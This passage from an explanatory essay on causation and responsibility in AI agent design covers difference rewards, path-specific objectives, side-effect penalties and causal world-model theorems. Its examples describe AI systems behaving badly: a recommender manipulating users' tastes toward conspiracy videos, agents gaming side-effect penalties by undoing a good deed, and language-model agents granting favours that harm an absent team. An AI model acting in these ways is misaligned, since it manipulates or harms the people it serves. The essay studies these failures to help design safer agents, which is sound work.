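Assassin's poisoning of the drink is still a cause on this definition. Changing only one killer's action would not have saved the victim, so the set has to include both killers' actions. Backup's action then drops out because Backup would have seen a clean drink. The bodyguard's action drops out because someone else's action was enough. The definition would be useful to a planner because the set in the first step is also the smallest combination of changes that would have prevented the death, like the set the rescuer needed in the bottle case.

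Triantafyllou and colleagues also adjust Chockler and Halpern's measure of degree of responsibility, which falls as the number of necessary changes rises, even when all the changes are to the same agent's actions. Under that measure, the assassin with two chances would get 1/2 for the death, because somebody would also have had to stop his second attempt. The new measure doesn't count an agent's own background actions, so the assassin gets 1. If the second attempt would have come from someone else, as with Backup, the degree stays at 1/2. An agent therefore can't reduce its responsibility by having a policy that would have made more mistakes later. The new measure also takes a weighted average over all the actual causes of the outcome, instead of using only the one that gives the agent the highest figure. Causes in which the agent took no part count as 0, so its degree of responsibility also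 depends on how many of the causes it took part in.

Simulations of the card game Goofspiel, a standard benchmark for multi-agent learning, tested how often the definitions disagree. In one version the players take 12 actions in total, and most games have at least 13 actual causes of the final outcome under Halpern's modified definition.

| Problem, in most of the games | Modified definition | But-for test |
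|---|---|---|
| Actions counted as causes although the agent's information would have changed | 2 or more of 12 | 3 or more of 12 |
| Causes that rely on more changes than necessary | 4 or more | None |

Correcting both problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on how the degrees were calculated, so the choice of definition matters a great deal to anyone who uses these figures. But the experiment measures departures from two principles that Triantafyllou and colleagues chose themselves, so it can't show that their definition is the right one.

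When chance affects the outcome, the method also has the difficulty that Dawid raised about patients, because models that fit the same probabilities can give different answers about a particular game. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a class of models that rules out one kind of unintuitive answer. An engineer, unlike a court, can rerun a simulation with the same random numbers and one action changed, but the result still depends on how the program uses those numbers.

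### Learning from what each agent did

Engineers often study past actions only to improve later ones. When a team of learning agents gets a single reward for its joint performance, each agent needs an estimate of how much its own action helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues distinguish it from their own aim, accountability.

One common solution is a difference reward. Let G be the team's reward. After each attempt, the training program compares the actual reward with what the team would have got if one agent had done some default action instead:

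D = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with this agent's default action)

For the robots, let G be the time saved minus the cost of relaying the floor, and let going round be the default.

| What the other robot did | G if this robot crosses | G if it goes round | Difference reward for crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | −90 | −95 | +5 |
| Went round | −95 | 0 | −95 |

When both robots cross, each therefore gets a positive reward for its part in ruining the floor. If the other robot crosses with probability p, the average difference reward for crossing is 5p − 95(1 − p) = 100p − 95, which equals U(cross) − U(go round) in the causal formula. The training program therefore estimates influence, even though it calculates each reward from a particular past attempt.

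A counterfactual baseline works similarly, but instead of using one default action, the program averages over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how often its current policy takes them. Suppose a robot crosses half the time. If the other robot has crossed, the baseline is the average of −90 and −95, or −92.5, and crossing scores 2.5 above it. If the other has gone round, the baseline is −47.5, and crossing scores 47.5 below it. These scores differ from the difference rewards, but the same action scores higher in each case.

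Neither method identifies which robot did the damage. If one robot crosses a moment before the other and ruins the floor, both get a difference reward of +5, because the floor would still have needed relaying if only one of them had crossed. The owner might want to bill the first robot's company, but these rewards wouldn't help identify it.

When agents act in turn, the result also depends on whether the calculation lets later agents respond. If it holds the assassin's action fixed, the bodyguard gets a penalty for not putting the antidote in the wine. Next time he protects the wine, and the assassin poisons the water. If the calculation lets the assassin respond to each of the bodyguard's options, the estimated outcomes are the same. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops models in which an analyst can ask how agents would adapt their strategies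 to a change. It mentions blame and intention as possible applications, so the same model could help an engineer and an investigator answer different questions.

Credit assignment therefore combines choosing actions with assigning responsibility only for someone who, like Schlick, judges past acts in order to change future ones. Influence is a sufficient causal concept for such a person, but a team that learns from it can keep making a poor choice. If each robot starts out crossing more than 95% of the time, both learn from difference rewards to keep crossing, at −90 per attempt, although both would do better by going round.

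A training program that gave every actual cause the full penalty of 100 would solve this problem. Crossing would score −95 whatever the other robot did, and going round would score 0, so both robots would learn to go round. But the same rule would give the wrong result in Beckers's bombing case. Turning the switch on would bring an expected penalty of 40 and leaving it off 60, so the agent would learn to turn it on, which guarantees the explosion.

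## A recommender system that can change its users: how an agent models its own influence

A recommender system is a program that decides what a website shows each visitor. If it earns a reward for every click, it can get more clicks by showing visitors what they already like or by changing what they like.

Suppose a user sees one video a day. Today the system can show a cookery video, which the user will click with probability 0.5, or a conspiracy video, which the user will click with probability 0.3. The cookery video doesn't change the user's tastes, so tomorrow's best video will again have a 0.5 chance of a click. The conspiracy video makes the user want more conspiracy videos, so tomorrow's best video will have a 0.9 chance. Over two days, the expected number of clicks is 1.0 if the system shows the cookery video today and 1.2 if it shows the conspiracy video. A system that ranks videos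 by the total clicks that would result from showing them will choose the conspiracy video, although it suits the user less today.

The designers could penalize the system for changing the user's tastes, just as Suzy could assign negative utility to being the one who broke the window. But they would have to decide which changes are bad and how bad each one is. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the system's incentive to change the user's tastes without making those decisions.

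### Cutting the route through tastes

They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs may be delicate, and so may the machinery that computes the agent's own reward. Their method takes five steps:

1. Draw a causal influence diagram, which is a causal model that marks some variables as the agent's choices and others as its rewards. Here, one arrow leads from today's video to tomorrow's tastes and another from those tastes to tomorrow's click.
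2. Mark the delicate variables, here the tastes.
3. Choose a default action, such as showing the cookery video, and assume some policy for later days.
4. Work out what the user's tastes would be after the default action.
5. Score each video by the clicks that would follow if the system showed it but the user's tastes developed as they would have after the default.

The score is a path-specific effect, up to a constant. It measures the video's influence on clicks along every path except the one through the user's tastes.

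| Today's video | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total | Clicks tomorrow, route cut | Total, route cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Conspiracy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With the route cut, the system chooses the cookery video. The general argument uses an approach that Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* for finding an agent's incentives from the diagram alone. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if arrows lead from its choice to that variable and on to its reward. In the altered model, no arrows lead from the video to the tastes, so the system has no incentive to change them, though it may still predict accurately how videos change people.

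Designers can estimate the default tastes by simulating a policy they trust, using a rule for how tastes normally develop, or assuming that tastes stay as they are now. A poor estimate may lead to poor recommendations, but it does not bring the incentive back as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's own choice.

A second example shows what such an agent does when the delicate part of the world changes anyway. An agent fetching an ice cream can take a long path, which earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts on the way, or a short path, which would earn 10 but is blocked by a person standing beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent scored as if the person stayed on the short path takes the long one. But if it sometimes acts at random and happens to push the person in, it then takes the short path. Farquhar and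 colleagues consider this flexibility often desirable. The agent also has no incentive to pull the person out, because the method removes reasons to influence the delicate state, whether the influence is helpful or harmful.

### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. All three ways of estimating default tastes slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but the preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

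So the method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that influence nobody aims for is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since influences already pull people in many directions, but they acknowledge stability is hard to prove. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, the trained agent does not intend to change anyone's tastes. That might matter to someone assigning blame, but the user's tastes may still have narrowed.

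The score is also hard to measure because it combines the clicks that follow a conspiracy video with the tastes that follow a cookery video, and no trial can show the same user both on the same day. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these quantities for effects more than one step ahead, though a simulation can. Designers also need to draw the right diagram, observe people's tastes at least partly, and make the moral decision about what counts as delicate.

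None of this requires actual causation. The designers ask only what would follow from each video along the causal paths they have kept, not which video caused a particular user's obsession. But they deliberately leave some of the agent's real influence out of the score, so this method departs from causal decision theory.

### A harm that somebody else will probably do

Designers could instead penalise an agent for the harms it causes. Suppose a video promotes a fake cancer cure, and a user who sees it will suffer a harm valued at −10. If the recommender withholds the video, there is a 0.9 chance that another site will show it to the user. Showing it earns 2 in advertising.

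A system scored by everything that would result compares these values:

- Show: −10 + 2 = −8
- Withhold: 0.9 × (−10) = −9

So it shows the video. A system penalised only for harms it actually causes withholds the video. It still gets −8 for showing it, but gets 0 for withholding it, because another site would then be the cause of any harm.

If the values are right, the first system makes the better choice, because showing the video adds only 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected harm and gains 2 from advertising. The second system still seems more decent, and the user is slightly safer with it. Anyone who dislikes the first system's choice may be objecting to the values, since 2 is a high value to put on some advertising when the harm is only −10. The first rule is also worrying if every site uses it, because each may then show the video because it predicts that the others will, like the two robots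 on the wet concrete.

In the reverse case, another site is certain to show the user the video, but the recommender can prevent the harm by displaying a warning, which carries a penalty of 1. The first system judges actions by what would result, so it values warning at −1 and silence at −10, and it warns the user. If omissions are not causes, the second system values warning at −1 and silence at 0, so it stays silent.

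Counting omissions as causes would correct this. Silence would then be worth −10. Withholding the video in the first case would still be worth 0, because showing it would not have prevented the harm. But the designers would face the dispute over omissions, which Suzy could avoid by valuing outcomes directly.

### Compared with doing nothing

Researchers have mostly tried to limit unwanted effects without defining actual causation. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

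reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much weight that distance gets. The choice of baseline determines which changes we attribute to the agent.

The obvious baseline for the penalty is the state in which the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and the agent is penalised for it even though the customer does the eating, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

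A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, since the customer would have eaten anyway. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a continuing side effect, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward to remove that effect.

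Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a stepwise baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The agent is then penalized once for each effect, when it produces that effect. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks after the agent puts it on the belt, they run both the actual and baseline states forward with the agent inactive. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, for much the same reasons.

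The stepwise baseline has a drawback that matters for responsibility. Once an agent has put a vase on the belt and taken the penalty, the next baseline includes the vase's coming destruction, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to take the vase off again. People usually think that someone who has created a danger has a special duty to remove it, and an agent with that duty would need to keep track of what it had done.

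Both inaction baselines also fail to penalize Assassin. Krakovna and colleagues reason that changes the agent does not cause would also happen if it did nothing. But an agent can cause a change that would have happened anyway, so the penalty misses such changes, as the but-for test does.

The next table applies simplified penalties of this kind to the fake cure, counting harm directly. Krakovna and colleagues compare some measures that penalise only losses relative to the baseline and others that penalise gains too.

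| What the score counts, besides advertising and costs | Fake cure: show / withhold | Warning: warn / stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| All harm that would result | −8 / −9 | −1 / −10 |
| Harm the system causes, excluding omissions | −8 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Harm added, compared with inaction | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Any change in harm, compared with inaction | 1 / 0 | −11 / 0 |

The third rule gives the worst result for the user in both cases. Under it, the system shows the video because the harm was likely anyway, and does not warn the user because preventing harm earns no credit. The fourth rule even penalises the warning for changing what happens.

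A designer can avoid this by keeping the full value of the outcome in the score and subtracting a penalty for harm. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is the rate of harm relative to a reference action, multiplied by a weight. If withholding is the reference action and the weight is 20, showing the video is worth −8 − 20 × 0.1 = −10, against −9 for withholding it, so the system withholds the video. In the other case, the system still gives the warning. The penalty again relies on counterfactual harm, and the weight of 20 is a value judgement.

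Other designers penalise certain steps regardless of their consequences. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for completing its task and penalises it for breaking checkable rules on the way, such as changing something before reading it. With a small language model on computer-terminal tasks, this cut harmful actions about sixfold without lowering the success rate, which was close to zero with or without the penalties. Scoring an agent by such rules requires neither of the two causal concepts, but someone has to know beforehand which steps are dangerous.

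*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another at the expense of an absent team. With the penalty, the share of favours designed as traps that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. An alternative was to tell agents afterwards which piece of code had broken the tests. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so. The agents can use a finding about what went wrong to guide their next choice, much as in the game with the two switches.

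### What an adaptable agent must have learned

All these scores assume that either the designer or the agent can predict what would follow from each action. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that some agents must have learned to do this. If an agent can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment, one can derive an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's behaviour.

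The intuition in *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* is that an agent can keep getting good results through many disturbances only if it has learned what influences those results, what influences those factors in turn, and so on.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches actions. Suppose a recommender earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a user wants news or cookery. Experimenters make everyone visit in the evening, and the recommender shows news. They then apply this change only with probability q, and otherwise make the user want cookery. If p is the chance that an evening visitor wants news, then showing news succeeds with probability q × p. An ideal recommender switches to cookery when this falls below one half. If it switches at q = 5/7, then p must be 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7. If a similar test with morning visits gives 0.1, the experimenters can conclude,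 without looking inside the program, that the time of day influences what people want. The figures come from an example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must make good decisions under changes to every relevant variable and under random mixtures of these changes, though it is allowed to know which change has occurred. Some changes must alter the best decision. The result holds for "almost all" environments, excluding finely tuned ones in which, for example, a variable affects how widely the results vary but not their average. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than ideal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit weak influences.

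Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect its environment, which excludes any recommender that changes its users. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version without this assumption. However, the algorithm in their shorter paper does not recover the behavior of the variables that the decision directly affects, which in the video example are the user's tastes.

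Another theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals made up of as many as n steps. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that some action leads from one state to another. Then anyone who can observe the agent's choices among suitable goals can estimate P with an error of at most

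√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a video has a 0.2 chance of changing a user's tastes and δ is 0.2. With goals of up to 11 steps, the error could be as large as 0.2, so the estimate is almost useless. With 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.06. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore have learned fairly accurately what its actions do.

This theorem lets actions affect the environment, but it assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully and reach each from any other, and that the probabilities of an action leading from one state to another stay the same over time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe the environment only partially. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only goals it can achieve with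 its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities. A recommender that pursues only the immediate click might change its users without having any model of how it does so.

Adapting to new goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose users' moods and tastes always change together. A system can plan well by predicting both, without knowing which influences the other. It would need to know this if somebody started changing moods directly.

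These theorems count somewhat against the view that choosing needs no causal concept. Under the conditions Richens and Everitt describe, the facts about influence can be worked out from a complete list of the right choices for each change in the environment. Evidential decision theorists can say that an adaptable agent needs to know only which act would be good news after each change, but an agent that knew this would already have enough information to work out those facts. It need not represent them as causal, however, and the theorems do not show that it uses them in choosing.

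### Influence, but not actual causes

Richens and Everitt show that an ideal adaptable agent's choices determine the answer to every question about what would follow from an intervention. Their theorems cover influence but not actual causation, which depends on how a past situation would have gone if something in it had been different. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* places claims of this kind on a higher, counterfactual level, and Hammond and colleagues explain that evaluating them requires knowing the deterministic relationships beneath the probabilities.

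An agent could choose equally well without knowing whether the drug does nothing or saves and kills equal numbers of patients. But it would need to know this to say whether the drug had killed a particular patient.

The gap is smaller in a deterministic system, where an agent that knew the equations and what had happened would need only a rule for identifying the actual causes. The theorems do not provide that rule. Richens and colleagues say that a world model can support attribution "with additional structural assumptions".

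### Whether language models keep the questions apart

Language models learn from text in which people use "cause" both when choosing actions and when assigning responsibility. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) gave chatbots written versions of the diagrams philosophers use for preemption and similar cases. In all but two of the diagrams, GPT-4 correctly predicted whether the final event would occur, but it identified the causes correctly in only 13 of 25. It got the standard case of early preemption right, identifying the event that produced the outcome rather than the backup.

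*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,093 stories that end by asking whether one event caused another. The correct answers came from majority judgements in earlier experiments. Seven models scored between 59% and 65% without special prompting, and two models trained to reason at length scored 55% and 57%. Four people who tried a sample averaged 66%. GPT-4 reached 72% when it followed a procedure that separately considered actual causation, necessity, norms and intentions. Its accuracy still seemed to depend heavily on judging whether an event was necessary and very little on judging whether it was an actual cause. This suggests that GPT-4 was partly using the but-for test to answer a question about actual causation.

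These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer work tends to test the abilities separately. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists causal attribution and effect prediction as different tasks with different data. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), people label how responsible someone is for a bad outcome, considering whether that person contributed to it, could have acted otherwise, and had relevant knowledge or control. Because a single label covers both contribution and control, a model could match it without distinguishing them.

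A more direct test would be to ask a model two questions about the fake cure. First, given the probabilities and values, should the site show the video? Then, given that the site showed it and the user came to harm, who caused the harm? A model that distinguished the two questions would recommend showing the video, given those values, and then identify the site as the cause. A model that confused them might recommend against showing the video because the site would be the cause, or deny that the site caused the harm because another site would probably have shown the video too.
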